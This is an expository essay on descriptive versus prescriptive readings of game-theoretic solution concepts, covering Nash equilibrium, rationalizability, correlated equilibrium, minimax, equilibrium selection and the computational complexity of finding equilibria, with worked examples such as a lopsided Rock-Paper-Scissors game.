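# Descriptive and prescriptive solution concepts in multi-agent game theory

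## Two questions a solution to a game can answer

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what happens to each participant depends on what the others do. Examples include chess, auctions, wage bargaining and arms races. A solution concept is a rule that takes a description of the situation and picks out certain ways of playing it. The best known is Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950, but there are many others. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) thought it easy to name at least ten rival equilibrium notions with a serious claim to be the right one for just one class of games alone, those in which one player's move can reveal something to another.

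The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* begins with two hunters who set out after a stag and lose sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the stag, which takes both of them to catch, or go after a hare, which either can catch alone. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, and a hare to nothing. We can ask what a hunter should do and what she will do. An answer to the first question is advice, which we can challenge by attacking the reasoning behind it, while an answer to the second is a claim about behaviour, which we can challenge by observing how hunters behave.

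The same solution concept can answer either question, as Holt and Roth (2004) explain in *The Nash equilibrium*. If an adviser tells every player what to do and the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it, provided the others follow theirs. If the advice is an equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to ignore it. An equilibrium can also serve as a forecast, because it is a possible resting point for players who keep adjusting to one another in search of better results. Biologists apply it this way to populations without assuming rationality. Holt and Roth add a third use, in which the equilibrium is a self-enforcing agreement that needs no court to hold the players to it.

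The distinction between the two questions matters because evidence against an answer to one may not count against the answer to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran a game of this kind at the Rand Corporation in January 1950 to show that equilibrium need not predict behaviour well. Holt and Roth report that players in that experiment, and in countless later ones, often managed some cooperation. That counts against equilibrium as a forecast, but it does not show that defecting was bad advice to a player who cared only about her own payoff. It may not even refute the forecast,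 since players who care about fairness value the outcomes differently from the experimenter's table and are therefore playing a different game.

### The basic terms

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and each player's payoff at every possible outcome. The stag hunt has two players with two strategies each. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome. In the encyclopedia's version, each hunter gets 2 for a shared stag, 1 for a hare and 0 for coming home with nothing. Payoffs can't be compared between players, so a payoff of 2 for both hunters does not mean that they like the outcome equally.

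A pure strategy is a complete plan of action. "Hunt the stag" is one, while a pure strategy in chess has to specify a reply to every position the player might face. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as tossing a coin and hunting the stag on heads and the hare on tails. Holt and Roth point out that this mixed strategy can also represent a population in which half the members always hunt stag and half always hunt hare. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations, and much of the ambiguity in game theory comes from this double meaning.

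A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, such as "both hunt stag". A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the others' strategies. For example, the best response to a hare hunter is to hunt hare. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero at every outcome, as in chess with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, write uᵢ for player i's expected payoff, sᵢ for her strategy and s₋ᵢ for everyone else's. The profile s is an equilibrium if

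uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ. Holt and Roth give a handy test: if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. "Both hunt stag" passes it, and so does "both hunt hare". Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, as long as mixed strategies are allowed.

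In the evaluation of computer programs, a meta-game, or empirical game, is a game whose strategies are whole agents and whose payoffs are their measured results against one another. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) builds one from seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The versions use different combinations of simulated playouts, a network that evaluates positions, and a network that proposes moves. Each player picks a version, and the payoff is that version's win rate against the version the other player picked. This reduces the millions of possible lines of play in Go to a table of seven rows and seven columns. The table is an ordinary game, so every solution concept applies to it, and so do both questions: which program should a contestant enter, and which programs would remain after a long run of contests in which people drop the losers?

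### A lopsided game of Rock-Paper-Scissors

Omidshafiei and colleagues also use a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which some wins are worth more than others. They give its equilibrium as Rock with probability 1/16, Paper with 5/8 and Scissors with 5/16. The payoffs below have that equilibrium, and multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change it. Each entry is the row player's payoff. The game is zero-sum, so the column player gets the negative of that amount.

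| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Paper | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Rock smashing Scissors is worth ten times as much as Scissors cutting Paper.

To find the equilibrium, let the opponent throw Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Then Rock earns s − 0.5p on average, Paper earns 0.5r − 0.1s, and Scissors earns 0.1p − r. A player has no reason to mix all three throws unless they earn the same amount, and that amount must be zero because any mixture breaks even against itself. Setting the three expressions to zero gives s = 0.5p, s = 5r and p = 10r. Since the probabilities sum to 1, r = 1/16, p = 5/8 and s = 5/16.

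The mixture above is the only equilibrium, because no player can leave out a throw in equilibrium. Suppose one player never throws Rock. Scissors then always earns the opponent more than Paper does, so the opponent never throws Paper. Since the opponent never throws Paper, Rock always earns the first player more than Scissors does, so she throws only Paper. The opponent's best response is Scissors, but then the first player should throw Rock, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies if she leaves out Paper or Scissors instead.

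Each throw's equilibrium probability is proportional to the stake between the other two throws. Rock gets the lowest probability because the stake between Paper and Scissors is only 0.1, and Paper gets the highest because the stake between Rock and Scissors is 1. A player's probabilities keep the opponent indifferent among the throws. They are a poor measure of how good each throw is, since every throw earns exactly zero against the equilibrium mixture.

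Omidshafiei and colleagues call Nash equilibrium prescriptive because it tells the players which mixture to use, here 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, on the assumption that their opponents are rational. They contrast it with their own descriptive method, α-Rank, which scores agents by how much time an evolutionary process spends on each and gives all three throws one third. This fairly describes how those researchers use the two concepts, but calling Nash equilibrium prescriptive is too hasty as a general claim, and the best evidence against it comes from Nash himself.

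### Nash's own two readings

Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis ended with a section on what equilibrium points might mean in practice, which he left out when he published the rest of the work in 1951. The section contains two quite different interpretations, which Giocoli (2004) describes in *Nash Equilibrium*.

Nash called one interpretation of equilibrium "mass action". He imagined a population of participants for each position in the game, so Rock-Paper-Scissors would have a population of row players and a population of column players. Each round matches one randomly chosen member of each population, and every pure strategy has a stable average frequency in its population. The participants need not know the structure of the game or reason well about it; they only gather experience of how well each pure strategy does. Nash argued that if they learn which strategies do best, they will use only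 those. Each population's average behaviour then puts weight only on best responses to the other's average behaviour, so the two together form an equilibrium.

In the lopsided game, mass action would mean populations with ten Paper-throwers and five Scissors-throwers for every Rock-thrower. No individual needs to randomise. Everyone breaks even on average, and nobody learns from experience that another move would earn more. If the populations were split into equal thirds, Rock would earn about 0.17 a round, Paper about 0.13 and Scissors −0.3, so the Scissors-throwers would earn more by switching.

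Nash showed that if the frequencies have stabilized and the participants have learned which strategies have the highest payoffs, then the frequencies form an equilibrium. He assumed this stability rather than deriving it, so his argument leaves open whether a population of learners ever settles. He expected only an approximate equilibrium in real life, because information about past rounds spreads imperfectly and frequencies fluctuate.

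His other interpretation concerns games that people play only once. Nash asked what a rational prediction of rational play would look like. He said that it should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce and use it, and that knowing what the others will do should not give any player a reason to depart from it. The last condition restates the definition of equilibrium. This interpretation requires the players to know the full structure of the game, and Nash described it as "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing" one.

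The uniqueness condition is stricter than it seems. Nash used "solution" to mean the set of all a game's equilibria, and only when the players could each pick a strategy from a different equilibrium and still end up in one. The stag hunt fails this condition because a hunter following the stag equilibrium and a hunter following the hare equilibrium do not make an equilibrium together. In Nash's sense, the stag hunt has equilibria but no solution. Someone who wants a rational prediction for it will need something besides the payoffs.

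Both readings are forecasts rather than advice, and for the one-shot reading Nash even said what an experiment would find. The one-shot forecast, however, depends on the answer to the "should" question. Holt and Roth explain that perfectly rational players can work out the advice for themselves, so the analyst predicts that they will do what they ought to do. When real players are not perfectly rational, the prediction may fail even if the advice is sound.

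In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two owners of mineral springs, each choosing how much water to sell given the other's output, and located the equilibrium where their best responses meet. Economists argued for decades about how the producers were supposed to reach it, because they confused two different accounts. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, traces the confusion to the question of what the producers know. Critics thought Cournot was describing producers who foolishly fail to solve a model they know. But producers who know the model can go straight to the equilibrium, and those who don't can sensibly approach it by adjusting their output. Streb calls these the rational and adaptive interpretations, each of which makes sense on its own terms, and finds both in Nash's thesis.

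### Eductive and evolutive, normative and prescriptive

Later game theorists draw much the same contrast with the terms *eductive* and *evolutive*, usually credited to Binmore. In an eductive account, players reach an equilibrium by reasoning about the game and each other before anyone moves, while in an evolutive account they reach it by adjusting through trial and error, imitation or natural selection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "eductive or epistemic" for the whole project of treating game theory as a theory of rationality.

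"Eductive" and "evolutive" describe how players reach an equilibrium, and they are not synonyms for "advice" and "forecast". An evolutive account can support advice, because a newcomer to a population that has long since settled at an equilibrium cannot do better than to copy its habits, even if a mindless process produced them. And Nash's rational prediction is eductive but is not advice to anybody.

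Four other adjectives are very common, and authors use them loosely. Strictly, *normative* claims concern what ideal rationality requires. One example is the claim that two perfect reasoners who know the lopsided table, and know each other to be perfect reasoners, ought to mix Rock, Paper and Scissors in the ratio 1:10:5. *Prescriptive* claims concern what a player should do under stated assumptions about the other players, who may be far from ideal. Suppose the opponent throws Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns an average of 0.225 a round, Rock 0.125, Scissors −0.475 and the equilibrium mixture 0, so the right prescription is Paper every time, at least until the opponent notices.

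A *descriptive* claim is about which behaviour occurs or persists under a specified process, such as the share of Paper-throwers in a population whose members copy whoever did well last round. A *predictive* claim is about what will happen in a particular case, such as how often the finalists in next month's tournament will throw Paper. Descriptive theories are the natural source of predictions, but a description of an idealised process may predict nothing about any actual tournament. In Nash's one-shot reading, the prediction comes from a theory of ideal rationality instead. Many authors write "normative" where they mean "prescriptive", as Omidshafiei and colleagues do when they call Nash equilibrium normative "in the sense that it prescribes how a player should behave".

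### Five agendas for learning in games

For that remark they cite, among other works, Shoham, Powers and Grenager's *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006), which in fact distinguishes the two words. Its subject is multi-agent learning, where several agents learn at once and each is part of what the others are learning about. The field had produced many proofs that various learning rules converge to a Nash equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues asked what the proofs were for, and concluded that researchers were pursuing at least five different agendas, often without saying which.

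The *computational* agenda treats learning as a way to calculate a solution. In fictitious play, for example, each player repeatedly makes a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. George Brown proposed this procedure in 1951 to compute equilibria of zero-sum games, so it did not have to describe how people play. For this purpose, the procedure should converge to equilibrium.

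The *descriptive* agenda is to find out how people, animals or organisations actually learn when they interact. A convergence proof contributes little to this agenda until someone has shown, for instance in a laboratory, that the learning rule resembles what real learners do. Shoham and colleagues complain that theorists sometimes neglect this step because they are keen to find any process that leads to the equilibria they already believe in. The complaint applies equally to population models that are meant to describe real populations.

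Shoham and colleagues use *normative* in a much narrower sense than usual, and they admit to choosing the word for lack of a better term. The aim of their normative agenda is to determine which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other. For example, one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might use fictitious play while the other uses Q-learning, which keeps running estimates of how much each action is worth. The two rules are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching to another way of learning. The strategies here are whole learning procedures, so it doesn't matter whether the moves converge to the equilibrium of a single round. Shoham and colleagues knew of only one piece of work that took this approach and noted that some game theorists reject it outright, but they considered it legitimate.

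The remaining two agendas are prescriptive, meaning they concern how agents should learn. In the *cooperative* version, a designer controls all the agents, such as the local controllers of one large system, and wants them to do well together. Equilibrium rarely matters here because an agent that must run its given algorithm cannot deviate from it. The designer can judge the result by the value the team achieves and by how much computation, communication and time it uses.

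In the *non-cooperative* version, the designer controls a single agent and wants it to earn a high reward among others. What counts as high depends on the other agents, so the designer has to specify which opponents she expects and why it is reasonable to expect them. Powers and Shoham had proposed such a standard in 2005. Their standard requires an algorithm to come close to the best possible payoff against a chosen class of target opponents, to fall at most slightly short of what it could have guaranteed itself against anyone else, and to perform well against copies of itself. Shoham and colleagues state explicitly that convergence to an equilibrium is not a goal in itself on this agenda.

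## How much rationality it takes to justify an equilibrium

An adviser who recommends a Nash equilibrium relies on assumptions about the player she is advising, and usually about the opponents too. Adding these assumptions one at a time shows how much advice each supports.

The weakest assumption is that the player is rational. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) call a player rational if she maximises her expected payoff given her beliefs, even if those beliefs are unfounded. For example, a hunter who is certain, without evidence, that her partner has gone after the stag is rational if she goes after it too.

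Rationality rules out some strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more against everything the opponents could do. No belief about the opponents can make a strictly dominated strategy the best choice, so a rational player never uses one. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is strictly dominated, so an adviser can soundly recommend defecting without knowing anything about the other prisoner.

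Sometimes a strategy is strictly dominated only by a mixed strategy. Suppose a player can choose Left, Middle or Right, and the opponent has two moves. Left earns 3 against the first move and 0 against the second, Right earns 0 and 3, and Middle earns 1 against both. Neither Left nor Right always beats Middle, but a coin toss between them earns 1.5 on average against either move, so a rational player never chooses Middle. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, and in two-player games every other strategy is a best response to some belief. Rationality alone therefore excludes only strictly dominated strategies in these games, and the stag hunt and Rock-Paper-Scissors have none.

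### Rationality as common knowledge

To get further, the players have to reason about each other. Suppose one of the two hunters dislikes venison, so that a shared stag is worth only 0.5 to her while a hare is still worth 1. Hunting hare now strictly dominates for her. Her partner has the usual payoffs and no dominated strategy, but if he knows her payoffs and knows that she is rational, he should expect her to hunt hare, so he should hunt hare too. In larger games the reasoning can take many more steps, and he may need to know that she knows that he is rational, and so on. Game theorists usually assume this infinite series and call it common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

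Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (1984) and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (1984), published in the same issue of *Econometrica*, worked out what common knowledge of rationality implies. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the opponents, where that belief gives weight only to strategies that are best responses to beliefs of the same kind, and so on. Asheim and Dufwenberg describe the rationalizable strategies as those that survive iterated elimination, which deletes every strictly dominated strategy, then every strategy that is strictly dominated in the smaller game, and repeats until none are left to delete. With three or more players, the rationalizable strategies are exactly the surviving ones only if a player may believe that her opponents' choices are correlated. Brandenburger and Dekel call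 this version correlated rationalizability in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (1987).

Common knowledge of rationality does not imply that players will play a Nash equilibrium, as a small game shows. Rowena and Colin each choose Heads or Tails. If the coins match, Rowena wins 2 from Colin, and if they differ, he wins 2 from her. Either player can instead pass and collect 1 from the bank, in which case an opponent who chose a coin gets 0. Rowena's payoff comes first in each cell.

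| | Colin: Heads | Colin: Tails | Colin: Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowena: Heads | 2, −2 | −2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Rowena: Tails | −2, 2 | 2, −2 | 0, 1 |
| Rowena: Pass | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every strategy here is rationalizable. Rowena can play Heads because she expects Colin to play Heads. She can expect that because he would play Heads if he expected her to play Tails, she would play Tails if she expected him to play Tails, and he would play Tails if he expected her to play Heads. This returns to Rowena playing Heads, so the same reasoning can repeat indefinitely. Passing is also rationalizable, since it is the best response to an opponent who passes.

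However, only one profile is an equilibrium, and in it both players pass. Whatever the opponent does, a player's payoffs from Heads and Tails average zero, so at least one of them is less than the 1 from passing. In equilibrium, each player therefore uses at most one of Heads and Tails. If Rowena sometimes plays Heads and never Tails, then Colin, who wants a mismatch, can't win with Heads and never plays it. But then Rowena's Heads never matches, so she would do better to pass. The same argument rules out Tails. Rowena must therefore pass, and so must Colin.

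The game adapts an example from *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games* (Hu and Kaneko, 2026), which covers only pure strategies. The paper's version of the game has one equilibrium in pure strategies and a second in mixed strategies.

Suppose that Rowena and Colin both play Heads and Colin loses 2. He reasoned coherently in expecting Rowena to play Tails, but he was wrong. Bicchieri (2009), in *Rationality and Indeterminacy*, describes this as a gap between beliefs that are consistent within each player's head and beliefs that are consistent between players. Common knowledge of rationality ensures the first kind of consistency but not the second.

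Hu and Kaneko nevertheless argue that Nash's theory is the better account of a reasoning player. A player who follows Nash's theory chooses an action that is best against all the decisions she predicts the other might make, whereas a rationalizable action need only be best against some of them. They consider it arbitrary to pick one prediction out of several without a reason, and disrespectful of the other player's independence. This is a fair complaint about rationalizability as a guide to forming beliefs, but it does not show that Colin violated any requirement of rationality, since he did maximise his expected payoff. Anyone who advises equilibrium play still needs another premise.

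### Knowing what the others expect

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, explains why the usual argument for equilibrium is unsatisfying even when the equilibrium is unique. Rowena should play her equilibrium strategy if she believes Colin will play his, he will play his if he believes she will play hers, and so on. These beliefs are justified only by each other, so the argument gives the players no independent reason to hold them.

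Aumann and Brandenburger looked for premises that would justify a Nash equilibrium. They begin with an easy case, in which every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will do. The players' choices then form a Nash equilibrium. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it assumes that the players already know what they were trying to work out.

Their theorem for two players is more informative. They call a player's probabilities for what the other will do her conjecture. If each player knows both sets of payoffs, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, her conjecture about him and that she is rational, so any move he thinks she might make must be a best response to her conjecture. The same is true of any move she thinks he might make. Each conjecture therefore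 gives weight only to best responses to the other, which is what an equilibrium requires.

We can test this on the coin game. Suppose again that Rowena expects Heads and Colin expects Tails. If he learned that she expects Heads, he would realise that she will play Heads and could no longer expect Tails.

The theorem concerns the players' beliefs, and their actual moves may look different. In the lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game, each player's beliefs about the other's move may match the equilibrium mixture, and both may still throw Rock without randomizing. In this reading, a player's mixed strategy describes her opponent's uncertainty about a move she has already chosen.

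Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger premises when there are three or more players. The players must still all know the payoffs and know that everyone is rational, but their conjectures must now be common knowledge. They must also share a common prior, so any differences between their probabilities come from differences in their information.

An example from Aumann and Brandenburger shows that agreement about each individual opponent is not enough for equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while a third player, Matt, chooses West or East. West pays Matt 3 if the pennies match and nothing otherwise, and East always pays him 2. In equilibrium the pennies are independent and match half the time, so West is worth only 1.5 and Matt should choose East. But if Matt thinks that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails and that their pennies will match three times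 in four, West is worth 2.25, so he chooses it. They construct a situation with these beliefs in which there is a common prior, everyone's rationality is common knowledge and every player knows the others' conjectures. The outcome is still not an equilibrium, because the conjectures are not common knowledge.

For two players, then, the theorem requires less knowledge of rationality than rationalizability does. Each player has to know that the other is rational, but neither has to know that the other knows it. The theorem also assumes that each player knows what the other expects, which reasoning alone does not guarantee. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer may know the statistics a salesman has on how customers bargain, and therefore know what he expects of her. They don't make much of the example, but the buyer's knowledge in it comes from the record of past customers and not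 from analysing the game, so even this argument for equilibrium among reasoning players relies partly on experience.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. Aumann and Brandenburger intended them as a description of what players do and believe, not as advice: "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what." An adviser can still use the theorem. If she announces a profile to all the players and they all expect one another to follow it, she gives them the knowledge they lacked. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey disputed a separate question with John Harsanyi, namely whether one player should follow equilibrium advice that the others may not have heard.

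### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann (1987) assumes a common prior and common knowledge of rationality, but does not require the players to know one another's conjectures. From these assumptions he derives correlated equilibrium, a broader concept than Nash equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a strategy profile from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player her own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

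Aumann illustrates this with the game of chicken. If both players yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both stand firm, both get 0. The mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only Rowena yields, or only Colin yields. If the mediator tells Rowena to yield, Colin is equally likely to have been told to yield or to stand firm. Rowena then expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from disobeying. If she is told to stand firm, she can infer that Colin will yield, so obeying earns her 7 and disobeying earns her 6. Both players average 5, compared with about 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where each yields with probability 2/3.

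Aumann's derivation of correlated equilibrium doesn't require a mediator. Each player has some private information about the world and chooses the best action given that information. An outside observer who holds the common prior but has none of the private information can assign a probability to every combination of actions. These probabilities form a correlated equilibrium because each player's action is already the best one given what she knows. The proof takes fewer than a dozen lines. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

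In the coin game, common knowledge of rationality alone doesn't rule out any strategy, but adding a common prior rules out everything except the equilibrium, in which both players pass. Passing always earns 1, so a rational player who chooses Heads or Tails must expect at least 1 from it. Under a common prior, each player's average payoff must then be at least 1, so the two payoffs must add up to at least 2 on average. They add up to 0 when both players choose Heads or Tails, to 1 when only one passes, and to 2 when both pass, so the prior must assign probability 1 to both passing.

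Without a common prior, the players' rationality implies very little about how they will play. Aumann describes a zero-sum game in which the row player has an obvious best strategy that wins her 1. He then gives the players different priors, so that each rationally avoids the obvious strategy and expects to win 3 from the other. One of them must be wrong, but their individual rationality does not rule this out.

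Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that probabilities should reflect information, so two people with the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. Most accounts of individual rationality allow people to start from different opinions, and two strangers, or two programs trained on different data, may never have shared a starting point.

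### Where equilibrium comes with a guarantee

In two-player zero-sum games, the advice no longer depends on what the opponent thinks. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for these games in 1928. Write u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff when she plays the mixed strategy x and the column player plays y. For every finite game of this kind there is a number v, the value of the game, such that

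max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

The row player has a strategy that earns her at least v on average whatever the column player does, and the column player has a strategy that limits her average payoff to at most v whatever she does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of such strategies.

The lopsided Rock-Paper-Scissors game has a value of 0. Every throw averages 0 against the equilibrium mixture, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who uses the mixture also averages 0 against any throw or combination of throws. This holds whether her opponent is rational, irrational or fully informed of her probabilities. She only needs to know her own payoffs and to choose in a way that the opponent can't predict.

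The guarantee also helps with an old puzzle about mixed strategies. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, ask why anyone would bother to randomise when, in equilibrium, each move in the mixture does just as well on its own. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mixture, throwing Paper every time earns the same 0, but it loses 0.1 a round to an opponent who notices and switches to Scissors. Randomising protects a player from being wrong about her opponent, so it has no benefit if she is certain of what he will do.

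A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but their strategies are interchangeable, so the players don't have to agree on which equilibrium they are playing. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, and that the row player follows the first while the column player follows the second. Playing x guarantees the row player at least the game's value v, and y′ holds the row player to at most v. Neither player can therefore gain by switching, so (x, y′) is an equilibrium too. This means that every two-player zero-sum game has a solution in Nash's strict sense. Hu and Kaneko think that reasoning alone can settle what to play when equilibria are interchangeable, but that players otherwise need something extra, such as a social norm.

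Interchangeable strategies can still look different in play. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compared several standard algorithms on small zero-sum games with many equilibria. CFR+, a method from computer poker, tracks how much better each action would have done and outputs an average of the strategies it has used. R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, repeatedly adjusts a strategy while pulling it towards a reference strategy, and outputs the final version. On 162 randomly generated games where both methods converged, R-NaD always found the most random equilibrium when it started from uniform play, while CFR+ found a less random one in 94% of the games. In Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, the first player's bluffing frequency was 0.18 with R-NaD and 0.07 with CFR+.

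The value of the game is the same whichever equilibrium is played, so the choice only matters against opponents who make mistakes. Even then, the difference was small. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's equilibrium did better against opponents who folded or called too often, but by less than 0.02 a hand, which is smaller than the error at which Leal counts an algorithm as having converged. In two of the matrix games, CFR+ did better against 17 of the 25 flawed opponents and R-NaD did better against the rest. Leal's study covers only tiny games, and his general account of how R-NaD selects an equilibrium is still a conjecture. But the study does show that "play the equilibrium strategy" can be incomplete advice even where equilibrium is easiest to defend, although the choice it leaves open doesn't affect the guaranteed value.

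### The stag hunt and the choice between equilibria

Outside two-player zero-sum games, both the guarantee and interchangeability can fail. In the stag hunt, a hunter who follows the stag equilibrium while her partner follows the hare equilibrium gets nothing. Only hunting hare guarantees a payoff of 1, and a hunter can work that out without the idea of equilibrium.

Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions don't help a hunter choose between stag and hare. If the hunters know each other's expectations, those expectations will form an equilibrium, but it could be the one where both hunt stag, the one where both hunt hare, or the mixed one where each hunts stag half the time.

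Game theorists have tried to rule out equilibria that look less reasonable than others. Bicchieri gives the example of a seller who asks either 1 or 2 dollars for something worth 3 to the buyer. In one equilibrium, the buyer plans to refuse the higher price, so the seller asks for the lower one. But a buyer faced with a price of 2 would gain 1 by accepting, and the seller knows it. Subgame perfection, which requires the players' plans to remain an equilibrium at every later stage of the game, eliminates this empty threat. It doesn't eliminate either equilibrium in the stag hunt, where the hunters choose at the same time and neither equilibrium involves a threat.

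Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten addressed the full problem in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. They wanted a procedure that would pick exactly one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, so that rational players could each apply it and reach the same answer. One part, the tracing procedure, starts from rough initial beliefs about what everyone will do and gradually adjusts them until they settle on an equilibrium. Their two best-known criteria are payoff dominance and risk dominance.

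One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Risk dominance compares how much players lose by being wrong. In a game with two players and two strategies each, we multiply the losses that each player would incur by deviating alone from an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

With the payoffs used so far, both equilibria of the stag hunt have a product of 1, so neither risk-dominates the other. Suppose instead that a shared stag is worth 3 and a hare 2. A hunter who abandons the stag equilibrium loses 1, and one who abandons the hare equilibrium loses 2, so the products of the two hunters' losses are 1 and 4. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, but the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. A hunter who thinks her partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 1.5 from hunting stag and 2 from hunting hare. She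 should hunt stag only if she thinks the probability that he will do so is more than two-thirds.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority and so chose the stag. In 1995 Harsanyi proposed a new theory that relied on risk dominance instead. Since even Harsanyi changed his mind about which criterion rational players should follow, a hunter can hardly be sure that her partner has settled on the same one as she has. Bicchieri argues more generally that attempts to narrow down the equilibria predict an outcome only if the players share the same principles and know that they share them. A selection theory can coordinate people who have all adopted it, but it doesn't give a player who has only worked out the payoffs a reason to think that the others have adopted it. Models of populations with random mistakes also select between the two equilibria, without assuming that anyone reasons about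 them.

### Advice that may be too hard to compute

So far we have assumed that the players can work out what the equilibria are, but Nash's existence proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou, gives strong evidence that no fast way exists. It shows that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that this is true even for two players.

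PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution is guaranteed to exist but may be hard to find. The task is like looking for a dead end in a network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. A driver who starts at a junction with a street out but none in must eventually reach a dead end, because there are finitely many junctions and returning to one would require an extra street leading in. But a short description can define a network with more junctions than there are atoms in the universe, and nobody knows a general shortcut to the end.

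A problem is in PPAD if we can translate it into a search of this kind. It is PPAD-complete if we can also translate every other problem in the class into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for solving them all. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though no one has proved that it doesn't. Finding an approximate equilibrium is still hard if the approximation has to be very close. Selecting among equilibria appears to be even harder. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified payoff, and most researchers believe that NP-hard problems are harder than PPAD-complete ones.

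This is an objection to equilibrium as advice, since there is little point in telling someone to do what neither she nor any computer can work out in time. It is also a problem for Nash's rational forecast, which requires the players to deduce the prediction themselves. The objection is weaker against the other concepts. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can efficiently find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. It also finds correlated equilibria in any game whose payoff table is small enough to write out, because, as Aumann points out, the conditions that define them are linear inequalities.

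The hardness results concern the worst case as games grow, and many particular games are easy to solve. A computer can solve the table of seven AlphaGo versions almost instantly. But it could not even write down the table for Go itself, which has a row for every complete plan of play. This is true even though Go is a two-player zero-sum game, the class for which the theory's advice is best.

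## Whether equilibrium is good advice to a single player

Advice about a game usually goes to one player. A bidder at an auction, or the designer of a single trading program, controls only her own strategy. If she plays her part of an equilibrium, she may have no reason to think that the others will play theirs. *Management Science* published an exchange in 1982 and 1983 about whether such a player should care about equilibria at all.

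### The dispute of 1982 and 1983

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, began this debate by treating probabilities as degrees of belief, so that a player can assign a probability to her opponent's next move just as she assigns one to rain tomorrow. Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, later set out their premises. A player should maximise her expected utility given her probabilities for the others' moves, but this standard does not determine what those probabilities should be. Whether her opponent is rational, whether he thinks she is, and what he wants are empirical questions, which she should answer using whatever evidence she has about how he behaves. Players can meet all these requirements without reaching a Nash equilibrium or any other solution proposed by game theorists.

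The conclusion follows from the premises. The coin game in which Rowena and Colin both rationally play Heads is an instance of it.

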